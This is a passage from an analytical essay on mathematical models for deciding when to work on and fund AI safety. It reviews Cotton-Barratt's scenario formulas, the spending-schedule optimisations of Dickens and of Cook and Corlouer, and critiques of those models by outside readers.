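| Probability, early over late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 2.6 to 26 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Relevance of present work, early over late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.6 | not used |
| Total work, late over early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.5 to 9.9 | not used |
| Past work, late over early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 | not used | 0.2 to 2.2 |

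With the median estimates, the direct-work formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as one on the late problem. The field-growth formula gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

Combining the most extreme answers gives direct-work results ranging from about 0.12 to 153. But these extremes mix different people's answers. Cotton-Barratt lists the estimates by ratio and not by person, so perhaps nobody held the beliefs that produce either extreme.

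The table is a better guide to how much the disagreement mattered. In the direct-work formula, the risk that one researcher's estimates would reverse another's advice comes mostly from the ratio of total work. It is the only input that reverses the median answer on its own, and only the lowest of its five estimates does so. The answer reverses at the point where the late problem gets about three times as much work as the early one. With the probability ratio at its median, 19 of the 25 possible pairings of a relevance estimate with a total-work estimate favour early scenarios. With the lowest probability estimate, 17 do, and with the highest, all 25 do.

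The field-growth formula is less stable. Both of its ratios can reverse the answer.

### Inputs that nobody estimated

The respondent who answered 1.4 for total work expected the late problem to get little more useful work than the early one, despite the extra decades. One defence of this appears in replies to a forum question, *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*. If only work in the last ten years before AGI matters much, and the world is still neglecting the problem by then, people will be no better prepared for a late arrival than for an early one. People may therefore disagree about the ratio because they disagree about "crunch time", the period that Gietelink Oldenziel's critics and supporters also argued about.

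The same reply gives an example of how to get this input wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the field grows ten-thousandfold and a 50% chance that it stays about its current size. The value of present work on the late problem then falls only by half, because in half of the cases the field hasn't grown and an extra unit of work still counts in full. Using the field's expected size, which is 5,000 times today's, would make present work seem 5,000 times less valuable.

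Cotton-Barratt had warned about this: his formula needs the expected value of 1/r in each scenario, not of r. If the late problem is equally likely to get the same amount of work as the early one or 19 times as much, the average is 10, which matches the median estimate. But the correct figure for the formula is 1.9, which lowers his answer from 3.3 to 0.63. He doesn't report which kind of average his colleagues had in mind. A careful person could make this mistake in prose for years, and the equation makes it easy to spot.

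The answer also depends on the shape of the success curve, which Cotton-Barratt did not ask his colleagues about. He admitted in an appendix that the logarithm was "doing quite a bit of work". If success instead rises with the square root of total work, ten times as much total work reduces the value of another unit by a factor of only about 3.2. The median answer then drops to 1.04, practically a tie. If returns don't diminish at all, total work doesn't matter and the answer is 0.33. He noted that his argument for the logarithm can fail when people know that the problem requires at least a certain amount of work, or have a slow method that is sure to succeed eventually.

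The logarithm also rules out an argument that Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, calls "playing to your outs". Someone who thinks an early arrival almost certainly ends in disaster may prefer to work on late scenarios, where success is achievable. This makes sense if the success curve is S-shaped, because extra work then does little when the chance of success is close to zero. The logarithmic curve is not flat at the start, so a pessimist cannot express this belief by changing Cotton-Barratt's ratios.

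The most important missing input concerns the choice between the two formulas. A reader told that the truth lies between 3.3 and 0.66 might split the difference and favour early scenarios. That would be a mistake, because the two effects are of very different sizes. A unit of work on the late problem raises the final total by a fraction n/r directly, and by 1/h through growth. Suppose the final total will be 100 times the work done so far, and present work is fully relevant. Growth then contributes 100 times as much as the direct effect. If the true growth effect is only a tenth as strong as the formula assumes, it is still ten times the direct effect, and the combined ratio of early to late is

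(3.3 × 1 + 0.66 × 10) / (1 + 10) = 0.9

This slightly favours the late problem. The two problems tie when growth contributes about seven times as much as the direct effect.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on late scenarios is useful mainly because it attracts more work, but he was less sure how this compares with the direct value of work on early ones. His formulas can be used to make that comparison once someone estimates how much the field will grow and how much current research contributes to that growth. In 2015 the field was tiny and might have had decades to expand, so even a weak effect on recruitment could have been decisive. Ord's emphasis on growth is therefore better supported than the figure of 3.3 suggests.

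### How much the exercise added

The direct-work formula is a product of three numbers, and it is hard to think of a timing model more open to the charge of restating its assumptions. It has no interactions or thresholds, and raising any of its ratios raises the answer in proportion. Once a person has supplied the ratios and accepted the logarithm, they only have to multiply to get the answer.

It is unclear whether Cotton-Barratt's colleagues already held the conclusion. He could have tested this by first asking them how much early-scenario work was worth compared with late-scenario work, then checking their answers against the products of their own ratios, but he doesn't report doing so. The only evidence that the conclusion wasn't obvious is that Ord had overlooked the hedging argument.

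Cotton-Barratt drew a more modest conclusion from the numbers. He inferred that neither scenario outweighs the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project aimed at one is often better than a typical project aimed at the other. This holds at the medians of both formulas, but not for someone whose own estimates give a figure near 153. The conclusion is useful to somebody choosing between projects who might otherwise dismiss all early-scenario work because an early arrival is unlikely.

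Cotton-Barratt also asked, without using a formula, whether people would neglect early scenarios if left to themselves. They might overinvest, since people like problems to be close and concrete. But someone who gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards, and he thought this deterrent was stronger. He was more willing to recommend extra work on early scenarios because the models and this informal argument both supported it, but he still called the models' support weak.

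### Later estimates

Cotton-Barratt hoped that people could quickly narrow the disagreement by sharing their reasons, but there is little sign that they tried. Delaney observes that researchers have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones give them more influence. He lists arguments on both sides without quantifying them, and tentatively suggests planning around the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord accepts that the present neglect of AI safety creates an "extra multiplier" for direct work now, which he says sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He gives no figure for the multiplier. He also suspects that people in the field undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results.

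Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* starts with estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. The author multiplies the first share by 3 and the last by 1/3, because work counts for more when fewer people are doing it and the situation is easier to predict. This raises the weight of the years before 2029, relative to those after 2036, from 0.375 to about 3.4. The result is close to Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 only by coincidence, since the two calculations cover different periods and this one uses shares of importance instead of probabilities.

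The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author warns that they may be "totally wrong". They could be quite wrong without changing the result of the post's example, which is about whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that makes a person 40% more effective until 2036. Without multipliers, the student gives up the 15% of importance that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% that falls between then and 2036, or 18%, so the degree is worth it. A multiplier of 1.2 on the years before 2029 would cancel that advantage. The multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has no effect by then.

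Cotton-Barratt's formulas count every averted catastrophe equally, but in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is likely to be better. They each multiplied four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, to estimate how good that future would be if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor's results for the three dates were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

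Their absolute figures differ by a factor of three to five, but their ratios are close. Taylor valued the future after a 2035 arrival at 1.29 times the future after a 2027 arrival, and MacAskill's figure was 1.54. Ratios remove any disagreement that changes every scenario by the same factor, which is a good reason to ask for them, as Cotton-Barratt did. Publishing the inputs also lets readers check the arithmetic. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75 and leaves her ranking of the dates unchanged.

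Forethought also reported how the exercise changed the researchers' opinions. They had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, because short timelines seemed so chaotic. While filling in the probabilities, they realised how much the growing chance of Chinese dominance counted, in their view, against long timelines, and they were no longer sure. They added that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. Their change of mind came from having to consider each factor separately, before they multiplied anything.

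## Numerical optimisation of safety spending

Cotton-Barratt's formulas give the value of a single unit of work. A funder with savings has a harder problem, because what it spends this year changes how much it will have next year and how useful the next dollar will be. Modellers therefore write programs that search for the best spending schedule. Dickens did this in 2021 with a small model, and Cook and Corlouer did it in 2022 with a much larger one. Many of the results are unsurprising. The surprising ones need a closer look, because they may come from the choice of equations rather than from anything about AI.

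### One decision per decade

Dickens had spent about 200 hours on models in which humanity faces some risk of extinction in every period, but he could not solve them. In *Giving now vs later for existential risk* he simplified the problem by allowing only two dates for giving, now or a century from now. The resulting rule is to give now if the probability of extinction is higher than the interest rate. A year later he thought of a different simplification and wrote a working program in an hour.

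The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, the median and spread of the amount of research that safety requires, and the median and spread of the date of AGI. The donor chooses what share of its capital to spend in each of the next 20 decades. Dickens used decades because a yearly version had too many variables for his software. For each decade, the program combines the chance that AGI arrives, the chance that the research bought so far is enough, and the logarithm of the money left over. It then searches for the combination of 20 shares that gives the highest expected score.

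If the median date for AGI is 2050, the donor does best by spending nothing while AGI is very unlikely, raising spending to a peak of about 3% of capital a year within a few decades of 2050, and reducing it afterwards. If the median is 100 years away, the best schedule is nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the best schedule is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI hasn't arrived.

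Dickens had wanted to check whether the intuition about short timelines involved a mistake about exponential growth. These results confirmed the intuition, but he admitted in a footnote that the model might contain the same mistake.

The 50 years of zero spending are less intuitive. They depend on the assumption that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the donor loses nothing by waiting and then rushing. When a reader asked about labour, Dickens reran the program for a field with 1% of the people it needs, whose capacity grows by 20% a year through recruitment. With a 2050 median, the program's solution was for the field to do nothing but recruit until 2050, and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He then changed the code so that researchers stay in the field after doing research, and the solution for the next three decades was the same. Neither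 run penalises hurrying, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a field could start so late.

### What leftover money is worth

In Dickens's earlier draft, where money had no value after AGI, the donor spent a much larger share each decade. If returns were low and timelines short, the donor spent a little at first and then everything left, usually in the decade of greatest risk or just before. If returns were high or timelines long, the donor always kept some money back. When leftover money was given a value, short timelines still led to faster spending, but the amounts changed a great deal. The 5% maximum that Dickens thought noteworthy appears only in the later version.

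One reader preferred the draft, arguing that if friendly AGI secures an astronomically good future, a donor's remaining capital hardly matters, so the donor should just maximise the chance of that future. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI. He claimed that the new version's result was stronger, but not that it was more accurate. Cook, commenting in 2025 on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, guessed that capital will most likely be useless after superintelligence, which favours the draft.

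The way Dickens values leftover money also raises a difficulty about size. On the assumptions he lists, extinction scores zero and survival scores the logarithm of the remaining capital M, so the expected score is Q × ln M. Suppose a donor with $1 billion can raise the chance of success from 50% to 51%. The largest share s of the money worth paying for this solves

0.51 × ln(M(1 − s)) = 0.50 × ln M

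s is 33% if the donor counts in dollars (ln M = 20.7) and 13% if it counts in millions of dollars (ln M = 6.9). The choice of unit sets how much better survival is than extinction, and none of the six inputs represents that judgment. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the unit, but the percentages could.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, dropped the value of leftover money and the investment return. He assumed that he should give the same amount every year until the singularity, after which he expects his money not to matter. Someone who knew it was t years away would give 1/t of the starting sum each year. Someone who thought five and ten years equally likely would average the two plans, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. With a median timeline of seven years, Dickens calculated that he should give about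 20% in the first year, four times his old maximum.

Dickens assumed the even spread because he was unsure whether early or late donations do more good. The calculation does correct one easy mistake, which is to give 1/7, or 14%, because the median is seven years. The average of 1/t is higher than 1/7 because the chance of a very early date raises it a lot. Cotton-Barratt's warning about averaging 1/r concerns the same mistake. A reader objected that the investment return was too important to leave out, and thought AI funds might earn 50% to 100% a year. Dickens expects about 5%, which he said would barely change the answer.

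### Cook and Corlouer's equations

Cook and Corlouer imagine one funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Cook, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, later explained that the project began with a narrower cause, preventing AI from creating suffering on a vast scale, which does have roughly one large funder. The figures below come from the version on the Center's website, which differs in places from the one on the Effective Altruism Forum.

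The funder can buy research, which includes technical knowledge, trained people and safe AI systems. It can also buy influence, meaning some control over how developers build AGI, through personal connections or policy. If M is money, R research and I influence, and the funder spends x a year on research and y on influence, the yearly changes are

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = xᵃRᵇ − uR

I′ = c(t)yᵐIⁿ − vI

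Unspent money grows at rate r. The exponents a and m set how quickly returns diminish within a year. With a = 0.3, doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more research, and spreading a sum over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it all in one year. The exponents b and n set how much easier or harder further work becomes as the stock grows. Research goes out of date at rate u and influence fades at rate v. The factor c(t) falls over time because other groups also want to influence AI developers.

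Research and influence combine into a single quantity that Cook and Corlouer call preparedness:

S = (wRᵏ + (1 − w)Iᵏ)^(1/k)

Here w is the relative importance of research, and k sets how well one stock can replace the other. With equal weights, 100 units of research and 1 unit of influence give a preparedness of 50.5 if k is 1 and 21 if k is 0.3, the default. If k is −10, preparedness is only about 1.1, because the scarcer stock limits it.

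The success curve is the logistic function

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

which rises from near 0 to near 1 in an S shape. It reaches 50% when S equals S₀, and l sets how steep it is. The website leaves out the reciprocal, but without it the formula gives values above 1, which cannot be probabilities. The funder wants the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the timeline distribution and d is the discount rate. This is the general timing model with an S-shaped success curve and continuous time. Leftover money has no value in it, as in Dickens's draft.

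### How the program finds a schedule

Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole schedule instead of a single number, because there are too many possible schedules to check each one. The method gives each stock a shadow price, the amount the final score would rise if the funder had one more unit of that stock on a given date. On the best schedule, a dollar spent on research, a dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved must all add the same amount to the final score, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money between them.

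For research with b = 0, this condition gives

x = (0.3 × price of research / price of money)^(1/0.7)

Spending rises 2.7-fold when research doubles in value relative to money. The funder spends something every year, because the first dollar spent in any year is extremely productive. Dickens's model has no such yearly effect, so his donor can wait for 50 years.

The value of additional research on a given date is the sum, over all later arrival dates, of the probability that AGI arrives then multiplied by the slope of the success curve at the preparedness reached by then. The slope is l × Q × (1 − Q), which is greatest when the probability of success is 50% and close to zero when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

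The funder knows its stocks at the start. At the final date, it should have no money left, and research and influence should have no further value. The program starts with an estimate of the whole path and adjusts it until the equations hold throughout and the path matches both the starting stocks and the final conditions. A path can meet all these requirements without being the best one. Cook and Corlouer added steps to avoid inferior solutions but warned that the program doesn't always find the best one.

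### Forty inputs

A user can set around 40 parameters. The default values are Cook's, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". These are some of the most important parameters, with Cook's 90% ranges.

| Input | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of unspent money in 2022 | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
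| Growth of unspent money eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Yearly returns to research spending (a) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Yearly returns to influence spending (m) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on new research (b) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Rate at which research goes out of date (u) | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Rate at which influence fades (v) | 0.25 | 0.15 to 3 |
| Discount rate (d) | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

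Cook based the 20% on the money available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers. He estimated this at $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in 2022, counting the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after publication. Much of that growth came from new donors, but the equation treats it as interest. In the model, a funder who spends a dollar therefore loses new donations that the dollar would have earned as interest, which makes saving look better than it is. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady flow of outside donors and doubted that it would change their advice much.

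The modellers thought the model's biggest weakness was that it mostly ignores research funded by others. This omission is harmless if others fund little research, but if they fund a lot, the funder's own spending schedule hardly matters.

### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. The table gives the approximate average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, followed by the percentage by which the best schedule beats spending 2% on research and 2% on influence every year forever.

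| Difficulty of safety | Median AGI 2030 | Median AGI 2040 | Median AGI 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 37.6% | 18%; gain 18.4% | 15%; gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39.3% | 12%; gain 14.9% | 10%; gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12.3% | 8%; gain 5.85% | 5%; gain 1.55% |

Some of these figures are inconsistent across the website. Its discussion puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in its table. It also gives the rate for the hard case as either 8% or 6% for 2040, and as values from 5% to 9% for 2050.

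The rates vary sevenfold, but the gains are fairly modest. In a separate test, halving the starting money cut the score from 0.317 to 0.219. Judging by that test, a gain of 14.9% means a funder on the constant schedule does roughly as well as a perfectly timed funder with three-quarters as much money, which would be a serious waste. In the hard case with a 2050 median, though, the constant schedule scores almost as well as the best one, so it matters little whether the best rate is 5% or 9%.

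In both this model and Dickens's, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is closer, but the rates differ. Although the median AGI timelines are only two years apart, Dickens's donor spends 5% a year and Cook and Corlouer's funder spends 25% to 35%. The models differ in the value of leftover money, the growth rate and the penalty for rushing. Their agreement on direction is an example of robustness in Levins's sense, but a modest one, since nearly everyone already believed that spending should be faster when AGI is closer.

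### Sorting the sensitivity tests

Cook and Corlouer also changed other inputs one at a time, or in small groups, and recorded which results surprised them.

| Change | Early spending | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount rate | Rises | No surprise expressed |
| Weaker diminishing returns | Rises | Unsurprising |
| More starting money | Rises as a share of capital | Unsurprising |
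| Slower growth of money | Falls | No surprise expressed |
| Harder safety problem | Rises for a 2030 median, falls for 2040 and 2050 | Interesting |
| Research easier to do in parallel | Rises | Less surprising |
| Research harder to do in parallel | Rises | More surprising, left for later work |
| Fire alarm period before AGI | Rises | Perhaps unexpected |

The result on growth is more surprising than it was taken to be. In the two-period example, slower growth always favours earlier spending or leaves the timing unchanged, because waiting earns less. In this model, slower growth favours later spending, probably because growth also determines how much money the funder will ever have. Cook and Corlouer use the S-shaped curve to explain the effect of starting money. A rich funder can spend enough to reach the steep middle of the curve straight away, while a poor one has to save first. A funder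 whose money grows slowly may have to do the same.

### Harder problems and faster spending

If AGI is likely soon, a harder safety problem calls for faster spending, and if AGI is likely to come late, it calls for slower spending. The inconsistent figures for the hard case don't affect this, since every version of them gives the same direction. The comparison changes two inputs together, however. The chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium one and 4% in the hard one, while the steepness l drops from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05. The extra preparedness needed to reach a 50% chance is

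S₀ − S = ln((1 − q)/q) / l

where q is the present chance. This comes to 5.5 units in the easy case, 22 in the medium one and 64 in the hard one. The hard problem therefore needs nearly 12 times as much additional preparedness as the easy one.

A small change to the two-period example produces the same reversal. Suppose money doubles and early research is worthless by the late period, an extreme version of influence fading by 25% a year. With early probability p, the funder maximises

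V = p × Q(x) + (1 − p) × Q(2(1 − x))

If Q is logarithmic, the best early share equals p, the probability of early AGI, so it is 80% when p is 80% and 20% when p is 20%. If Q is linear, the best early shares in those two cases are 100% and 0%. Diminishing returns are the reason to split spending between dates, and without them a funder should spend everything on the date where money does the most good.

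This may be what happens in the larger model. On an easy problem, the funder can spend enough to reach diminishing returns, so it spreads its money. On a hard problem, it stays on the lower part of the curve, where returns are constant or increasing, so it concentrates its spending on early dates if AGI is likely soon and on later ones if it isn't. Cook and Corlouer didn't test this explanation, though they could have done so by varying l and the present chance of success separately.

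On this account, the reversal requires only that returns diminish more weakly for harder problems, not that the curve be S-shaped. It disappears with Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, where the limits on the problem's difficulty enter only as constants and cannot affect the best schedule. This surprising result therefore comes from the structural assumption, but it does give funders who disagree about how difficulty affects timing something to investigate. They can ask whether the next billion dollars spent on a hard problem would achieve more than the billion after it.

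The S-shaped curve also allows for "playing to your outs", where a pessimist about early AGI saves for a later date. Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally the best plan. The present chance of success must be very low but able to rise steeply within a few decades, the discount rate must be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. Their example has a 0.1% chance of success today and a discount rate of 0.5%. A pessimist who doesn't use a formal model could easily accept the argument without checking the other conditions.

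They also found the opposite case, in which a funder with a 2050 median should still spend fast because research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or is about to become expensive. This result depends on the model's assumptions about influence. Researchers could look for evidence on those assumptions, for example by tracking what it costs to change a developer's policy.

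### Serial and parallel research

The exponent b describes whether research gets easier or harder as it accumulates. It could get easier (positive b) if past work splits the problem into parts that many people can tackle at once, or harder (negative b) if progress comes to depend on a few questions that only a few people can answer. Cook and Corlouer tried 0.5 and −0.5, and both values led to more early spending than b = 0.

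The positive case sounds easy to explain, since early research makes later research cheaper and so the funder should start early. The equation doesn't support that explanation. If research never goes out of date, let E be the sum of xᵃ over all the years of spending. Solving the equation for R gives

R = (√R₀ + E/2)² when b = 0.5

R = (R₀^1.5 + 1.5E)^(2/3) when b = −0.5

where R₀ is the starting stock. In both cases only the total E matters, so a unit of effort adds the same amount to the final stock whether it comes first or last. Early effort does make later effort more productive when b is positive, but late effort benefits from everything before it by exactly the same amount. The exponent only changes how total effort converts into research, much as a different success curve would. The default decay of 3% a year weakens this equivalence a little, and in the direction of later work.

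Another problem with the test is that changing b alters both how productive research is today and how that productivity changes later. If the stock stands at 25 units, setting b to 0.5 makes a year's spending yield five times as much research immediately, and setting it to −0.5 makes it yield a fifth as much. Cook and Corlouer call the units of research "semi-arbitrary", so the size of this immediate change is arbitrary too. A fair test would hold present productivity fixed and change only the trend. Until someone runs that test, funders cannot draw reliable conclusions about serial or parallel research from the result.

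### Money for the last few months

The third surprise concerns the fire alarm period, which the main results leave out. When Cook and Corlouer let the funder spend 10% of its money in the six months before AGI, the score rose by 36%, and with 20% over a year it rose by 56%. The best schedule also spent more before this period, even though a funder that will get a warning has a reason to keep money in reserve.

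The S-shaped curve can explain this. Last-minute work raises preparedness in every year in which AGI might arrive, which moves the funder up the success curve. If it raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, the slope rises from 0.09l to 0.16l, and each unit of earlier research becomes 78% more valuable. But if the chance rises from 60% to 80%, the slope falls from 0.24l to 0.16l, and earlier research becomes a third less valuable. The alarm therefore strengthens the case for early spending when the funder is on the lower half of the curve. If the curve had diminishing returns throughout, last-minute work would always make earlier work less valuable.

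Cook's guesses about late spending have the same effect. He gave research an exponent of 0.05 during the alarm, because he expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people able to help. With an exponent that low, a funder with a hundredth of the money would still produce research 79% as fast. A funder therefore needs some money left when the alarm begins, but gains little from having a lot.

The answer could change if money spent later were more useful. Cook wrote to a reader that the main results were probably too high for anyone who expects many good opportunities after an alarm. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill thinks donors who wait will be able to spend their money on AI systems that fully substitute for human labour. That would make an exponent of 0.05 far too low. Manifund objects that other people's money will also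 have grown. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's philanthropic funding, but $10 billion later could be a small part of a trillion dollars a year from people who now hold shares in AI companies. The 2022 model has only one funder, so this objection doesn't apply within it. An outside reader also found a mistake in how the model compares money before and after the alarm, which makes the 36% and 56% unreliable whatever the exponent should be.

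### Capacity and crunch time

As a check, Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model in which the funder holds a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and people, and "crunches" some of it by using it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. The best crunching rate is up to about 3% a year for 2040 and 2050 medians and between 5% and 10% for 2030. They say this model also supports higher spending, but a rate of 3% is weak support for that, and the two models measure spending differently.

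Surprisingly, the heaviest crunching in every case begins after the year in which AGI is most likely. Around that year, the yearly probability of AGI is nearly flat, while capacity is still growing quickly. If capacity grows by 20% a year and the discount rate is 2%, it is better to wait until the yearly chance of AGI is falling by about 18% a year. A reader can check this reasoning without a computer. The result doesn't depend on the S-shaped curve, but it does depend on capacity growing that fast and on a timeline distribution that gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the next few years.

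### Sudden switches and better forecasts

An S-shaped curve can make the best schedule change abruptly. Far below its midpoint, the logistic curve is almost exponential. Under this approximation, the original two-period example, in which money doubles and early research keeps its value, gives a score of eˡ for spending the whole budget of 1 early and p + (1 − p)e²ˡ for saving it all. Splitting the budget always scores less than the better of these two options. If p, the probability of early AGI, is 60%, the funder should spend everything when l is below 0.405 and save everything when it is above. The rule that a funder should never save in this situation doesn't apply here because it requires diminishing returns.

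At the switching point the two plans are equally good, although they are very different. *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat* (2015) describes such thresholds in optimal control, also called Skiba points, where two optimal paths start from the same state and lead to different long-run states. Near the threshold, a tiny change in l changes which plan is best, but the funder would lose almost nothing by choosing the other one.

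Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found something similar in the full model. He considered a funder unsure whether to believe a timeline distribution with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. In the main model, small increases in confidence in the earlier distribution could shift the best schedule strongly towards early spending. But when confidence changed by less than ten percentage points, switching to the new best schedule improved the score little or not at all. A funder who went from almost certain of the later distribution to almost certain of the earlier one would gain about 40% by switching schedules, while a funder who changed their mind in the opposite direction would gain about 20%.

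This result answers a practical question that prose could not. Funders who give the two distributions roughly equal weight do not need to argue about whether the weight should be 45% or 55%. But large disagreements about timelines matter about as much as the difference between the constant schedule and the best one. Cook had less confidence in these numbers than in his earlier results.

### Uncertainty about nearly everything

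All these schedules assume that the funder knows the inputs, which is unrealistic when their ranges are as wide as Cook's. In November 2022 he added a Monte Carlo simulation that varied nearly all the main model's inputs but kept a few fixed, including past spending, and he looked for a policy that does well on average. The investment return could vary from year to year, so the funder could lose money. The funder could also spend some of its capital after a fire alarm.

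Among policies that spend the same share of capital every year, split evenly between research and influence, the best rate was 4% to 6%. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, it did best with about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook called these results preliminary because he had used few samples.

The 8% is a fairer comparison than the average of 25% for the years up to 2030, because a fixed rate has to work for many decades. It is still below most of the rates in the earlier table. The constant 4%, which was the poor alternative in that table, is now at the edge of the best range. Cook's claim that funders were spending too little still holds, since they spent at most 3%, but the case for spending several times as much is much weaker.

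Pindyck's complaint about Monte Carlo methods applies here too. Cook's distributions are guesses, and every draw uses the same equations, with one funder and a logistic success curve. The simulation can show that the advice holds for many values of l, but not that it would hold for a logarithmic curve. Even so, Cook later said he was confident that funders should spend faster. His conclusion depended mainly on when he expected AGI to arrive, and he would almost certainly have recommended less spending if he had thought it would probably not arrive this century.

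## Errors and disagreements found by outside readers

Cook and Corlouer published their equations, default inputs and code, so anyone could look for mistakes. Their readers' comments therefore test the defenders' claim that equations expose mistakes that are easy to miss in prose. A longer exchange in 2025, about a forecast of when AI will write software better than people, tests the same claim on a model that critics studied much more closely.

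### A result that changed with the unit of money

The economist Philip Trammell wrote Cook a few pages of comments and posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had only skimmed the work and barely read parts of the appendix. He thought this kind of model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect the behavior of others, such as AI developers. But he found mistakes large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. He advised anyone who wanted a number to start from this model and check its details carefully.

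His example concerns the fire alarm period. The model raises yearly research spending to a power, which Cook set at 0.3 for normal years and 0.05 after an alarm. But the result depends on the unit in which the money is measured. Suppose a funder could spend $1 billion a year either before or after the alarm.

| Unit | Amount | Output before the alarm (power 0.3) | Output after the alarm (power 0.05) |
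|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1,000,000,000 | 501 | 2.8 |
| Millions | 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Billions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trillions | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

A funder who counts in millions would conclude that money does 5.6 times as much before the alarm as after it. One who counts in billions would see no difference, and one who counts in trillions would prefer to wait. The choice of unit would not matter if both periods had the same exponent, because changing the unit would then multiply both outputs by the same factor.

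Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. He added that the model counts money in millions of dollars and starts with thousands of these units, so the smaller exponent does reduce output, as he intended. But nobody chose the size of the reduction, which depends on the unit used to count money. For example, a funder who spends 10% of $4 billion over six months spends at a rate of $800 million a year. If the model counts in millions of dollars, that money is about 5 times less productive than it would have been before the alarm. If it counts in thousands, the money is 30 times less productive.

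Cook planned to use one exponent for both periods and multiply the later output by a constant. The user would then have to estimate a meaningful quantity: how much research a given sum buys after the alarm compared with before. His Monte Carlo simulation already used the same returns to money in both periods, so this error doesn't affect the recommendations based on it.

This mistake arose when Cook turned the sentence "money will be less useful after a fire alarm" into a formula. Nobody could have found it in the sentence itself, which doesn't specify how much less useful money will be. Correcting the formula makes the model match what he meant, but we learn nothing new about AI safety from the correction.

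### One funder or several

Trammell's deeper objection was to the premise of a single funder. Finding the best schedule is an optimisation problem when there is one funder, but it becomes a game when there are several, because each funder's best schedule depends on what the others do. Trammell warned that such a game soon becomes intractable as the modeller adds complications. He said that treating the problem as a game partly explained why his own conclusions differed, though he didn't know which approach was the better guide for AI safety.

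He had studied the problem in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), which considers how one donor's schedule affects the spending of others who support the same cause. He developed the game further in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021). In that paper, each funder has a fixed budget to spend or invest, and some discount the future more heavily than others. They all fund the same public good, which benefits every funder no matter who pays. Spending has diminishing returns at each moment.

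A two-period example without interest shows how the game works. The value of each period is the logarithm of total spending in it. A patient funder with $30 million weights the periods equally, while an impatient one with $70 million weights the later period a quarter as much as the earlier one. If the patient funder controlled the whole $100 million, it would spend $50 million in each period, whereas the impatient funder with the same control would spend $80 million in the first and $20 million in the second.

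Now suppose they act separately, and the patient funder follows the single-funder advice by spending $15 million in each period. The impatient funder still wants totals of $80 million early and $20 million late, so it spends $65 million early and $5 million late. The patient funder's early money has only replaced money that the impatient funder would otherwise have spent. If the patient funder instead saves everything for the late period, the impatient funder spends its whole $70 million early. The totals are then $70 million and $30 million, which is closer to the even split that the patient funder wants.

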